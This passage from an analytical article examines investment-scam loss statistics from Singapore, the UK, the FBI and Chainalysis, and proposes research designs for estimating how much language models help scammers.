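A few cases can dominate police figures as well as surveys. In **Singapore**, one victim lost about S$125 million in cryptocurrency in 2024, more than a tenth of that year's total losses. Without that case, losses would have risen by about 48% from 2022 to 2024 instead of 67%. Losses fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier. That was before a law took effect in July that lets the police restrict the bank accounts of people they believe are being scammed.

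Since October 2024, the United Kingdom has required banks to reimburse most victims of these transfers, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The rule gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments and victims a reason to report them, so it can lower actual losses while raising the number of reported cases.

Losses to investment scams in Britain went against the general fraud trend, rising by 40% to £221.5 million in 2025 across nearly 15,000 cases, according to UK Finance figures reported by Eastern Eye. The police recorded losses of £879.8 million and more than twice as many reports. One likely reason for the gap is that many victims first send money to a cryptocurrency account in their own name and pay the fraudster from there. The reimbursement rule does not cover such payments, so fraudsters can keep banks from being liable by asking victims to take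 this extra step. The banks' figures therefore probably miss much of the fraud that ends in a fake trading platform.

Scammers use AI-generated websites, messages and cloned voices, and Eastern Eye links the rise in investment scams to them. The banks' totals, however, do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not.

The United States has the steepest long-term rise in reported losses. Total losses reported to the FBI tripled from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Investment fraud losses rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, for different reasons in each of the two years.

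| Investment fraud reported to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 |
| Losses | $4.57bn | $6.57bn | $8.65bn |
| Average loss per complaint | $115,500 | $137,100 | $118,500 |

In 2024 the number of complaints and the average loss both rose by about a fifth. In 2025 complaints rose by 52%, while the average loss fell by 14%. The fall came entirely from people who were under 60 or gave no age, whose average loss dropped from about $123,000 to $91,500. The average for people aged 60 or over rose from $194,000 to $208,000.

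Herley's model predicts more victims with smaller losses when conversation costs scammers less, because poorer targets become worth pursuing. But the same pattern would appear if people with smaller losses became more willing to complain. The FBI also intervenes more than it used to. Since 2024, its Operation Level Up has warned people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes, and 78% of those warned in 2025 did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that this saved victims about $226 million that year. That is under 3% of reported investment losses, too little to explain a 14% fall in the average loss.

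Comparing investment fraud with other crimes is a simple way to check the role of AI. Language models should help much less with card and cheque fraud, which does not require weeks of friendly conversation, than with investment fraud. Yet losses to card and cheque fraud rose by 41% in 2025, compared with 32% for investment fraud. Something that affects both, such as more reporting, may explain much of the rise. The comparison is rough, because the two crimes differ in many other ways.

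Chainalysis's global figures suggest slower growth than the FBI's. Scams took more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each year from 2021 to 2025, including the years before ChatGPT. If the estimate of $17 billion for 2025 is right, revenue has grown by at most 42% since 2021. That estimate includes about $3 billion that the company expects to find later, since it keeps identifying older scams. The estimate probably still misses a great deal, because Americans alone reported $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud to the FBI in 2025, and most victims never report.

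### What a causal estimate would need

Estimating uplift from loss data requires knowing when each scam operation started using a language model, its income before and after that date, and the income of similar operations that did not start at the same time. Complaint statistics contain none of this, and no reporting form could supply it, because victims don't know when a scammer started using a language model.

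Chainalysis may already hold much of the data for a study of uplift from AI tools, since blockchain records include the date of a scam's payment to an AI seller and the history of the scam's wallets. Researchers could compare each buyer with scams that had a similar income at the time but bought the same tool months later. Suppose the early buyers' daily income rises from $4,000 to $5,000 after the purchase, while the later buyers' rises from $4,000 to $4,600 over the same period. The early buyers would probably have gained $600 a day anyway, so the estimated uplift is $400 a day, or about 9% of $4,600. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 25%.

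This design accounts for differences in size, but an operation may buy tools because it has just hired staff or expects to grow. Researchers could check whether the buyers' income was already rising faster before the purchase. They could also apply the same analysis to purchases unrelated to persuasion, such as web hosting. If hosting appeared to raise income as much as AI did, the method would be measuring growth instead of the tool's effect.

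Account bans offer another way to measure uplift. OpenAI and Anthropic know when they closed a scam network's accounts, and tracing companies may know its wallets. If the network's income then fell relative to networks that kept their accounts, the drop would reflect what the language model had added. Part of the effect would be hidden, because banned scammers can switch to another company's model within hours, and romance-baiting payments arrive weeks or months after the conversations that led to them. The delay is shorter in task scams, where people pay within days, so the method would work better there.

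Researchers could also compare losses across languages. Before 2022, translation software handled some languages much better than others, so language models should have helped scammers most in the languages it handled badly. If losses rose faster among speakers of those languages than among others in the same country, with the same banks and reporting system, language models would be a likely cause. Police and regulators would need to record the language of the conversation in each report, which victims could give far more easily than they could guess whether the scammer used AI.
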